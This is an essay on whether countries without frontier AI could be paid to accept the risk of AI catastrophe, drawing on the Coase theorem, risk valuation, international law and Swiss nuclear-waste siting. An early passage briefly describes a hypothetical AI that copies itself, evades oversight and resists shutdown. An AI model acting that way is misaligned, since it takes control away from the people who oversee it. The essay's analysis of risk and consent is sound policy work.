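# Paying Countries Without Frontier AI to Accept the Risk of AI Catastrophe

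## What a country is asked to accept and what it is offered

A few companies in a very small number of countries build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people who work on it think it could cause a catastrophe, and the kind they describe would also harm other countries. This raises a question that economists have long studied for other dangers, such as factory smoke and nuclear waste: could those who create a risk pay others to accept it, and would the payment be fair and efficient?

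A country with no leading AI company carries the risk of AI catastrophe whether or not it agrees to. Foreign governments and companies offer it access to AI systems, investment in computing and skills, and sometimes a promised share of future profits. Nobody has asked the country to consent to the danger in return, though governments have begun to discuss benefits and dangers together. During United Nations meetings in New York in September 2026, Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who benefits from AI, who bears its risks and who is accountable when harm occurs, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Rahman counted 128 delegations that had raised AI at the UN that year, compared with five delegations four years earlier. US President Donald Trump, whose government would have the most to pay for, has called concerns about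 AI risk a "hoax", which complicates any negotiation.

### Who creates the risk and who bears it

A developer state is a country that hosts, and has legal power over, companies building the most advanced ("frontier") AI. In late 2026 that means mainly the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. The American lead is clearer among the very best models. In a new ranking published in late October by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, with a top score of 58, and Google came next. The best model from a company that lets anyone download its models was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 46. The order of models changes from month to month, but these two countries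 have stayed at the top. Britain is a borderline case because Google DeepMind has its head office in London but an American parent company.

The legal power to cut off access matters as much as the hosting. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes an export-control directive through which the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. A country weighing an offer of access has reason to consider that the access could be suspended in the same way.

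Every other country is a non-developer nation, meaning it hosts no such company but would suffer from an AI catastrophe. These nations range from Taiwan, whose firm TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, to countries with indebted governments. Grigorian (2026) points out in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that such governments have little money for an AI industry of their own and stand to gain mainly by using AI built by others.

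Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two main ways AI could cause a catastrophe. People could use AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, and an engineered pandemic would spread across borders as natural ones do. Or people could lose control of an AI system that copies itself, evades oversight and resists attempts to shut it down. Such a system could run on servers in any country. At the extreme, either could lead to human extinction. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Axios cites, judged that current systems cannot cause a loss of control, so the danger lies in future systems.

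Poorer countries may fare worse than others in catastrophes short of extinction. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that weak state institutions and recurring armed conflict would make the effects of advanced AI more severe there. Extinction would kill everyone, including people in the developer states. This gives a developer state a selfish reason to be careful, but a small one relative to the stakes. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if its government counts only their lives, it ignores about 96% of the lives that extinction would end.

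### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more, in part because people are estimating different events. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Their answers ran from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the averages. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about a far lower threshold of more than a million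 deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to institutions on a comparable scale. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked about extinction alone, and compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people trained in methods that have improved geopolitical predictions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give its results in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

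| Who gave the estimate | Event | By when | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% | *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% | *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* |
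| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |

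Estimates reported in the news tend to be higher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, but also that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

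Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has neither a class of similar past events nor a theory from which to calculate its odds. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the odds of an asteroid strike because they understand the physics. A forecaster's record on other questions does not help either. Suppose one forecaster knows the true odds of everything, and another is just as good but never answers below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart by their scores would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, so overestimates of rare disasters are practically impossible to detect this way. They also suspect that people who already worry about AI are overrepresented among those who answer such questions. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, whose mean estimate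 was 50.5% before the talks began, illustrates how much self-selection can shift an estimate.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that attention to speculative disasters draws it away from discrimination, lost privacy and other harms AI already causes. The organisers of the 2023 survey have replied to the charge that its wording drove its result. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the survey used four versions of the question, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That is good evidence that researchers hold a fairly stable belief, but not that the belief is accurate. An adviser can't settle the matter by asking a chatbot either. When researchers put the survey question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10%, probably because the models had absorbed the published polls.

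The critics are right that no single figure deserves trust, but they mainly object to using such figures to justify restrictions on what people may do. An adviser pricing an offer has a different task. A government that signs away an objection has put some value on it, and if it refuses to estimate the risk, it has in effect treated the risk as zero. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) rightly say in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, but general agreement that it is above zero. It is therefore sensible to test any offer against a range of estimates. The table's figures for this century run from 0.38% to 10%, a spread of about 26 times, and they do not describe the same event.

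### Paying for harm in theory

Economists call harm, or a risk of harm, an external cost when it falls on people who have no part in the decision causing it. The usual remedies were taxes and regulation until 1960, when the economist Ronald Coase argued that the parties could sometimes settle the matter between themselves. His example was a rancher whose cattle damage a neighbour's crops, but the same argument applies to a factory that harms its neighbours.

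Suppose a factory earns its owner 40 and does 30 of damage to a neighbour. The two together are 10 better off if it runs. If the law allows the owner to pollute, the factory runs, because the neighbour would pay at most 30 to stop it and the owner would want at least 40. If the law gives the neighbour a right to clean air, the factory still runs, because the owner can offer 35 for permission, which leaves each of them 5 ahead. If the damage were 50, the factory would close under either law.

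This is the Coase theorem: with clear rights, costless bargaining and enforceable contracts, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at first. "Efficient" means only that no possible gain is left unrealised. In the example, the neighbour loses 30 under one law and gains 5 under the other, a difference of 35 that matters greatly to the neighbour but does not affect efficiency.

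Economists still argue about the theorem. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) finds dozens of published versions, many of them inconsistent with one another, and works out one that holds as a matter of logic. In that version, the outcome is efficient if the parties are rational and bargaining is costless. For the outcome to be the same no matter who starts with the right, other conditions must also hold, including that lack of wealth does not keep people from expressing what they value. For example, a neighbour who faces damage of 50 from a factory but can raise only 20 cannot pay an owner who wants 40 to close it, so the factory keeps running even though closing it would be efficient. A poor country trying to pay a rich one to slow its AI development would be in the same position as the neighbour.

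Coase also argued that harm of this kind runs in both directions, because protecting the neighbour hurts the owner, and that the aim is to avoid the more serious harm. Slower AI development would likewise hurt non-developer nations by delaying its benefits. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions, and the World Bank has spoken of a century's development in ten years for countries that fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. Given these potential benefits, even a country that fears a catastrophe might not want development to stop.

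Four conditions matter for a bargain between states over the risk of catastrophe. The parties must be known, but the victims would be everyone alive, and the list of those who create the risk can grow because anyone can download and modify some powerful models. Rights must be clear, and they are not. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty under international law to guard against human extinction caused by AI, but acknowledge that no legal framework for doing so exists. Bargaining must take little time and effort, which is hard to arrange among nearly two hundred governments. Contracts must be enforceable, but no court can compel a great power to pay.

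The remaining condition is that money can compensate for the harm. Farmers and ranchers can take this for granted because a farmer can buy more seed. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so any payment for that risk has to be made beforehand.

The theorem is still useful here, even though AI fails most of these tests. Medema quotes one economist who confined it to a "transactions costs-free fairyland", but Coase never meant it as a description of the world. The bargaining result takes up 14 of the original article's 44 pages, and the article's larger message is that every real arrangement is imperfect, so we should compare them with each other. A flawed deal over AI risk may still be better for a country than no deal, and we can use the theorem's conditions to look for the flaws.

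### Accepting the risk or reducing it

A side payment is something of value given to a party so that it agrees to an outcome it would otherwise oppose. A state developing AI could pay another country for acquiescence, meaning that the country does not oppose or obstruct the risky development. A side payment could instead secure restraint, meaning that a developer slows or limits its own work or makes it safer.

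The factory example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the owner could install a filter for 10 that cuts the damage from 30 to 5. Without the filter the two parties are 10 better off together, and with it they are 25 better off. A deal in which the neighbour accepts 35 and breathes the smoke therefore leaves them 15 worse off together than the filter would. Under ideal conditions the owner installs the filter whoever holds the right, and the right determines only who pays for it, so the neighbour has to pay if the owner is allowed to pollute.

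The median risk estimate for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, so the experts evidently think something like a filter exists for AI. A world of rapid progress might differ in other ways too, so the gap does not cleanly measure what restraint would achieve, but it suggests that much of the danger depends on a pace that developer states can influence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a bargain for the strongest form of restraint, in which all the relevant companies and governments coordinate to halt the race.

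A developer state has reason to pay for the acquiescence of a country that cannot stop it only if that country could still hinder or help. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, think that some countries can, and name India, Singapore and Brazil. Such countries may host data centres where companies train models, or supply the workers whose ratings shape a model's behaviour, and developing countries have often influenced international rule-making. They concede that some of this depends on how companies continue to build AI. A developer state has little reason to pay for the acquiescence of a country with no data centres, no relevant workers and no coalition behind it.

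No parties to a published deal describe it as payment for accepting the risk of an AI catastrophe. Existing efforts to give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or part of the money AI earns are called benefit sharing. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, identify economic development, technological self-determination and geopolitical advantage as the three motives for it, and do not include compensation for danger. Recipients do not generally ask for benefits as compensation for danger either. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reported that the case for equal access at China's main AI conference in July 2026 was based on the digital divide.

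Two of the geopolitical aims that Clare and colleagues list come closer to payment for accepting risk. One is to grant access only to countries that adopt common safety standards, but this rewards the recipient's good conduct without committing the developer state to anything about its own. The other is to share benefits so that rivals have less to fear from losing the race, which could in time make restraint easier. Most existing offers are therefore best read as trade, aid or alliance-building. An offer can count as payment only if it gives a country something it would not otherwise have received, and some offers are worth less than they appear because the market would have delivered the same thing. People in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open models, hundreds of millions of times in all.

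An explicit deal would have to name the risk and the period it covers, state what the country gives up, and say what happens if the developer later takes more risk than it declared. Before asking for such terms, an adviser has to establish whether the country has a right to be free of the risk, since without one it is asking for a favour. The adviser then has to work out the total payment that would leave the country's people no worse off, by their own valuation, for bearing the stated risk. After that, the adviser can consider what form the payment should take and whether pledged shares of company profits could ever cover it. The adviser also has to judge whether a developer state would keep its word years later. Earlier cross-border deals over danger offer some evidence on this. Finally, the adviser has to decide how to bargain when many other countries are also bargaining with more than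 one developer. Whether the country should accept payment for bearing the risk or pay for the risk to be reduced depends on all of these answers.

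## Establishing who holds the right and who can give it up

The ideal conditions of the Coase theorem are far from met when a poor country is exposed to the risk of AI catastrophe, so who holds the right at the start can affect how much risk the world runs as well as who pays. If developer states have the right to impose the risk, a poor country's income limits what it can offer them to slow down. If the exposed countries have a right to safety, developers have to buy their consent, and the price those countries can ask is not limited by their income.

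### What a poor country would pay and what it would accept

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to be rid of a risk, and willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which that person would agree to bear it. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021), in *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem*, point out that the theorem implicitly assumes that the two are equal and that people behave the same way whether or not they start out with the right.

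Consider a person who lives on $1,000 a year and faces a one-off chance p of dying. Let u(m) stand for how much the person values being alive with m dollars, and count death as zero. The most the person would pay, x, and the least the person would accept, y, then satisfy these equations:

u(1,000 − x) = (1 − p) × u(1,000)

(1 − p) × u(1,000 + y) = u(1,000)

In the first equation, being safe but poorer is just as good as being exposed, and in the second, being exposed but richer is just as good as being safe. To get numbers, we can assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to u and that life on $250 a year is barely worth living.

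| Chance of death | Most the person would pay to remove it | Least the person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $14 | $14 |
| 10% | $129 | $167 |
| 50% | $500 | $3,000 |
| 90% | $713 | About $262 million |

The amounts in the middle column can't exceed $750, because that is all the person has. There is no upper limit on the amounts in the right-hand column, and no sum is enough when death becomes certain.

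At 1% the two columns agree to the nearest dollar, so in theory the starting right should hardly matter for small risks. But in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, Horowitz and McConnell (2002) looked at 45 studies and found that people asked on average about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The ratio was higher for things people do not ordinarily buy. Economists disagree about the cause. Many think people mind losses more than they enjoy gains, while others have shrunk the gap by giving participants more practice, so seven is only a rough guide.

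A gap of that size can make the outcome of a bargain depend on who holds the right. Take a country of 20 million people like the one in the table, facing a 1% risk. At $14 each, they would pay $280 million to remove it. If they want seven times as much to accept it, their consent would cost just under $2 billion. Suppose that removing the risk would cost the developer $1 billion. If the developer may impose the risk, the country's $280 million is too little to have it removed, so the risk stays. If the country holds the right, the developer saves money by removing the risk instead of paying for consent. Even the $280 million is optimistic, because it assumes that the government could collect every dollar its people were willing to pay.

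Both sides therefore have good reason to insist that the right is theirs. Deryugina and colleagues reviewed prominent American court cases over pollution and found that disagreement over who held the right was a major reason the parties went to court instead of striking a bargain.

### What international law gives an exposed country

The usual starting point is a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to let a tribunal settle it. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Canada paid damages, and the smelter kept running under limits on its emissions.

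That ruling is of little use against an AI catastrophe, since nobody can prove an injury that has not happened. Later law focused on risk instead. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from dangerous activities that are lawful in themselves. The articles define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which fits AI well. A state that hosts such an activity should assess the risk, notify the countries it is likely to affect and consult them about precautions. The two sides should seek a fair balance of their interests, considering, among other factors, how far each is prepared to help pay for prevention. If the talks fail, the exposed country has no veto, and the host may still go ahead as long as it takes that country's interests into account.

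The Commission added principles on loss in 2006. Under these principles, states should ensure that victims of cross-border harm receive prompt and adequate compensation, including by making operators liable without proof of fault and requiring them to carry insurance. Neither text is a treaty.

The International Court of Justice strengthened the duty of prevention in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that the duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant environmental harm. The size of the risk depends on both the probability and severity of the harm, and the greater the risk, the more care a state must take. The Court also rejected the argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one state to another. According to Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere's *ICJ* (Carbon Brief, 2025), it concluded that those harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations.

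*A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. If a developer state owes such a duty, paying one country for its consent can at most settle that country's own claim.

Druzin and colleagues make the fullest case that this kind of law already requires states to regulate AI. They begin with the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted at Rio in 1992, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Small island states relied on the principle in the climate talks of the 1990s, when the science was less settled than it is today. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators in 1991. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle now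 reaches beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies.

Druzin and colleagues also invoke the right to life, which requires states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, even if these are not imminent. In a complaint against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered deaths that rising seas might cause 10 to 15 years later. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for serious damage to people abroad from activities on its territory. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, so Druzin and colleagues place the duty on the states that host them, which would have to license and supervise dangerous AI work.

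The argument is respectable, but a developer state's lawyers could raise several objections. Disagreement over the probability of catastrophe is a bigger problem for the argument than low probability, which both the Commission and the Court allow for. The Court set a strict standard for climate change because science had "indisputably established" the risk, and no comparable agreement exists for AI. The standing of the precautionary principle is also uncertain. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general law. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice refused to treat it as shifting the burden of proof onto whoever runs the risky activity. Some older cases on the right to life are stricter still. People living near a Swiss nuclear power station lost at the European Court of Human Rights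 because they could not show that they faced a specific, grave and imminent danger.

The climate opinion may also not cover AI catastrophe, because it concerns harm to the environment, and a system that escapes human control or helps someone make a pathogen would harm people by other routes. The Court stated a wider duty in a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships, but that duty forbids a state only from *knowingly* letting others use its territory against the rights of other states.

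Even a court that accepted the whole argument might award nothing. The duty of prevention requires a state to take proper care, so a state that did so would not have breached it even if a catastrophe followed. The climate opinion does not address compensation for lawful acts, because the judges read the question as limited to wrongful ones. They also observed that no climate treaty contains the polluter-pays principle. International law gives a country very little basis for claiming payment for bearing a lawful risk.

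It would also struggle to find a court. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force. Druzin and colleagues think human rights bodies are a better route, since many can already hear complaints, but neither the United States nor China lets individuals complain against it to the Human Rights Committee. National courts offer little more, because liability rules for AI mostly stop at the border, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) shows. If a firm in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient can probably sue the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American company is responsible too.

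Countries without frontier AI still have one legal route, which is to have the UN General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on AI. No developer state can veto the request. The Assembly requested the court's climate opinion after Vanuatu took up a campaign begun by Pacific island students. An opinion on AI would not be binding, but a clear statement that developers must assess the risk and consult others would strengthen every exposed country's negotiating position. At present, such a country has a fair claim to care and consultation but only a weak claim to a veto or a payment.

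### A right to refuse or a right to be paid

Lawyers distinguish between who holds a right and how the law protects it. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the main options for protection in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can override the right without the holder's permission if they pay a sum that an outside body sets. The holder of an inalienable right cannot sell it. Applied to AI, these options give five possible arrangements.

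| Arrangement | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|
| Developer is free to act | Others must persuade or pay it to slow down |
| Exposed country has a property rule | Developer needs the country's consent, at the country's price |
| Exposed country has a liability rule | Developer may proceed if it pays a sum that a tribunal sets |
| Exposed countries may stop the work but must pay for doing so | A tribunal sets what they owe the developer |
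| Right to safety is inalienable | No payment makes the risk lawful |

The top row describes the current arrangement. The International Law Commission's recommendations are closest to the liability rule, with a duty to consult added.

The advantage of a property rule is that each country decides what its own safety is worth, but nearly two hundred governments would each hold a veto. Any of them could block development or demand an enormous sum to allow it. Calabresi and Melamed favoured liability rules in such situations. They gave the example of drivers, who cannot negotiate beforehand with everyone they might hit, so the law lets them drive and makes them pay for the injuries they cause.

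The comparison does not hold for the worst AI outcomes. Tran, who draws on compensation models from nuclear power and vaccine injuries, accepts that an AI catastrophe would exceed the capacity of any single state. Any payment for extinction has to be made beforehand, so a tribunal would have to put a price on the risk itself. For a poor country, the amount would depend heavily on whether the judges asked what its people would pay for safety or what they would accept to give it up.

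### Whether money can make a risk acceptable

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to letting people do whatever they like to one another as long as they pay full compensation. His first objection was that this would spread fear. If anyone may break your arm and pay for it, everybody lives in fear of a broken arm, but only those whose arms get broken are compensated. He also thought the rule divided the gains unfairly. Compensation that leaves victims exactly as well off as before gives the whole profit to the person who harmed them, while a seller who is free to refuse can hold out for a share. Both objections apply to AI. People who dread a catastrophe are harmed even if it never comes, and a developer that pays an exposed country only enough to offset the risk keeps all the profit from taking it.

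Nozick still thought that a ban on all risky acts would be absurd, since almost everything people do puts someone else in danger. He proposed that people may forbid an activity that is too dangerous, but if it is common and matters in ordinary lives, they must compensate for the disadvantage the ban causes. For example, they may keep a driver with epilepsy off the roads if they cover the cost of taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

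Halting frontier AI entirely would delay medicines and economic growth for many people, just as keeping Nozick's driver at home would disrupt an ordinary life. The extra danger from racing a rival or cutting short a safety test is much more like his example of Russian roulette. On Nozick's principle, an exposed country might owe compensation for a complete halt but nothing for an end to reckless development. Nozick was also suspicious of paying someone to leave you alone, because the payment buys only what you would have had if that person had never come near you.

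The economist and philosopher John Broome made a more radical objection in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose a new road will kill exactly one of the million people in a region. If nobody knows who it will be, each of them might accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death. Compensating everyone would then take $10 million, so a road worth $20 million looks like a good project. But if the victim's identity becomes known, no sum will compensate that person, and the same road no longer looks like a good project. Broome argued that a project cannot be good just because we don't know who it will kill. The $10 million therefore does not measure the cost of the death.

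Several economists, among them Michael Jones-Lee, replied within a year or so that people have to make decisions with the knowledge they have. People accept small risks of death every day in exchange for other benefits, as when they drive to save time or take dangerous jobs for better wages. The economists also argued that if every project had to satisfy the people it would turn out to kill, nobody could build a road or a hospital.

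The reply is convincing for small risks, and some estimates of the AI risk are small in this sense. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction is about 1 in 20,000 a year for each person, which is not far from the average American worker's risk of a fatal accident at work. The AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, still less than the risk American loggers face. Broome's example is so troubling because the road is certain to kill somebody, whereas an AI project with a 1% chance of ending humanity will most likely kill nobody, so there is no victim's name to put in the envelope. Broome's problem would apply to a smaller catastrophe that was certain to kill someone.

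Individuals accept risks for money, but that does not show that a government may do so on everyone's behalf. A logger chooses the job, knows the wage and can resign. People whose government accepts money for an AI risk may have had no say in it, and they cannot leave for a country where the risk is absent.

### Who can give consent

In international law a government speaks for its country, whether or not its people chose it. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state's valid consent can make an act against it lawful, within the limits of that consent. A state also loses the right to pursue a claim that it has waived or allowed to lapse by acquiescing. A country that accepted a developer's money and kept quiet could therefore give up more than it intended, so any agreement ought to state that the country waives nothing beyond the risk named in the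 agreement.

A government can settle its own claims more easily than those of its people, as the Marshall Islands found after American nuclear testing. If Druzin and colleagues are correct about the right to life, every government also has a duty to protect its own residents from AI, and taking a payment from a developer state would not release it from that duty.

The best evidence on how publics respond to such offers comes from Switzerland. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village being considered as the site of an underground store for low- and medium-level nuclear waste, and 50.8% said they would accept it. The economists then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate everyone in the village, and acceptance fell to 24.6%. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per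 person per year, and their size made no difference. Those who refused got a higher offer, up to $8,700, and only one of them accepted. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports a similar fall in a second survey of 206 people, from 41.0% to 27.4%.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that money had crowded out civic duty. People who would accept the nuclear waste store because the country needed one were no longer willing once they were offered payment. The offer might also have suggested that the store was more dangerous than they had thought, but few respondents agreed when the economists asked about this.

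The result is often cited, but it calls for caution because the answers were hypothetical. Each person also answered both questions in the same order, and no separate group heard only the offer, so some may have been reacting to the change in terms.

Only a quarter of Wolfenschiessen's residents had said yes when offered money in a survey, but the village later voted for a deal that included it. In 1994 the waste authority signed an agreement that gave the community 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for forty years, according to Année politique suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*, and the voters approved it. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, a paper from the national waste cooperative, reports local majorities of 63% for hosting the company that would build the store and 70% for the necessary zoning. The payment went to the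 community and not to individuals, which may have made it feel less like a bribe.

Studies elsewhere are divided:

- Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people across the United States. Annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition to a local store. Nevadans' views depended on how serious they thought the risk was to future generations, and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely.
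- A large randomised experiment on German power lines, *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017), found that payments to communities had no effect and payments to individuals lowered acceptance.
- Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found the opposite in a randomised choice experiment on nuclear waste in 2022. Financial incentives made people less inclined to enjoy nuclear power while leaving others to live with the waste.

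We should be cautious about applying any of this to AI. The Swiss villagers were asked to do their share for a country whose electricity they used. People in Bangladesh or Bolivia have no comparable duty to bear risks for American or Chinese companies, so a payment would displace less goodwill. The finding about trust seems more likely to apply, because trust in a developer's safety assurances matters at least as much when the developer is foreign. People would probably also be more willing to accept an offer that paid for hospitals or safety research than one that gave cash to each household.

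The Swiss case also shows that a host community's consent may not be enough. Wolfenschiessen had agreed, but the right to grant the mining concession belonged to the surrounding canton of Nidwalden. In June 1995, 52.5% of the canton's voters refused, although the deal would also have given its electricity company free power worth about 3.5 million francs a year. The waste authority returned in 2002 with a smaller plan, for a test tunnel, and 57.5% voted against it, Nuclear Engineering International reported. According to Swissinfo, the industry complained that a canton with 28,000 voters could decide for the whole country. Parliament later removed the cantons' veto. When Nidwalden voted again in 2011, nearly 80% were opposed, but the vote could no longer block the plan, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*.

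The village that stood to gain most said yes, while people a few miles away repeatedly said no. A developer that bought a capital city's consent with investment in data centres might likewise find that the rest of the country still refused. A veto also protects its holder only if the holder can keep it. Nidwalden lost its veto to a national parliament in which it had seats, and countries exposed to AI risk have no such representation in Washington or Beijing.

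A majority vote does not by itself justify imposing the risk on those who voted against it. Suppose nine-tenths of the country of 20 million would accept $14 each, and the other two million people would want $1,000 each. A payment of $14 to everyone would easily win a referendum but leave two million people worse off by their own valuation. About $2.25 billion would be enough to satisfy everyone, but only if the government could tell who really wanted $1,000. Once it offered more to people who objected, many more would object. Democracies impose risks on minorities all the time, and most of us accept this because we expect to be in the majority on other occasions, or because the minority also benefits from the project. A government selling its country's acceptance of the risk would need to show that one of those conditions held.

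Future people cannot vote or bargain, and extinction would prevent them from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether that would harm them. The International Court of Justice describes present generations as trustees who should pass on dignified living conditions, but it treats this as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a separate right that anyone could enforce or sell.

Future people are hard to compensate with money. A government might put part of a developer's payment into a fund for later generations, as some oil producers do with their revenues. But if no catastrophe happened, the fund would go to people the risk did not hurt, and after extinction nobody would be left to use it. Only reducing the chance of extinction would protect future people from it. A trustee may take a sensible risk with the beneficiaries' property for their sake, but may not keep a fee for doing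 so. By that standard, a government that accepts money for a risk to future people should spend it on making them safer or better off, rather than on this year's budget.

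## Putting a price on the risk for one country

A country that accepts money for bearing a risk should be paid at least enough to leave it no worse off by its people's own valuation. Economists have a standard method for calculating this total payment when the risk is small. The method fails for large risks, and above a certain level of risk there may be no payment large enough.

### From an American life to a Bangladeshi one

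The method starts from how people trade money against small risks of death. In an example from the OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, people would pay an average of $50 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, so 100,000 of them would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this $5 million the value of a statistical life. The name is unfortunate, because the figure applies only to small risks and is not a price at which anyone would sell their life.

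The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). American government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so a 1% chance of death costs each American about $100,000. Average consumption in the United States was $56,000 in 2023, so the cost is about 1.8 years of consumption. Jones uses the figure to argue for spending more on reducing the risk, but it can also be used to set a payment for bearing the risk.

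Few poorer countries have their own estimates of the value of a statistical life. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, looked for studies from 172 countries and found 26 usable ones, covering 15 countries, none of which still counted as low-income. Analysts therefore usually take an American figure and scale it down for income. How far they scale it depends on the income elasticity, which is the percentage by which the value of a statistical life changes when income changes by 1%. If people in a country have a quarter of the American income, the value is a quarter of the American figure with an elasticity of 1, and an eighth with an elasticity of 1.5.

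Robinson and colleagues recommend doing the calculation in three ways. The first two multiply income per person by 160, which is the American ratio, and by 100, which comes from an older OECD review. The third scales down the American figure with an elasticity of 1.5, but never to less than 20 times income. They prefer the third because poorer people spend a larger share of their income on necessities. The evidence for 1.5 is weak. They got it after discarding 12 results as implausibly high or low, and leaving out every ratio well above the American one almost guarantees an elasticity above 1. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found an elasticity of about 1 for lower-income nations. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* also recommends 1, with 1.5 as a check for poorer countries.

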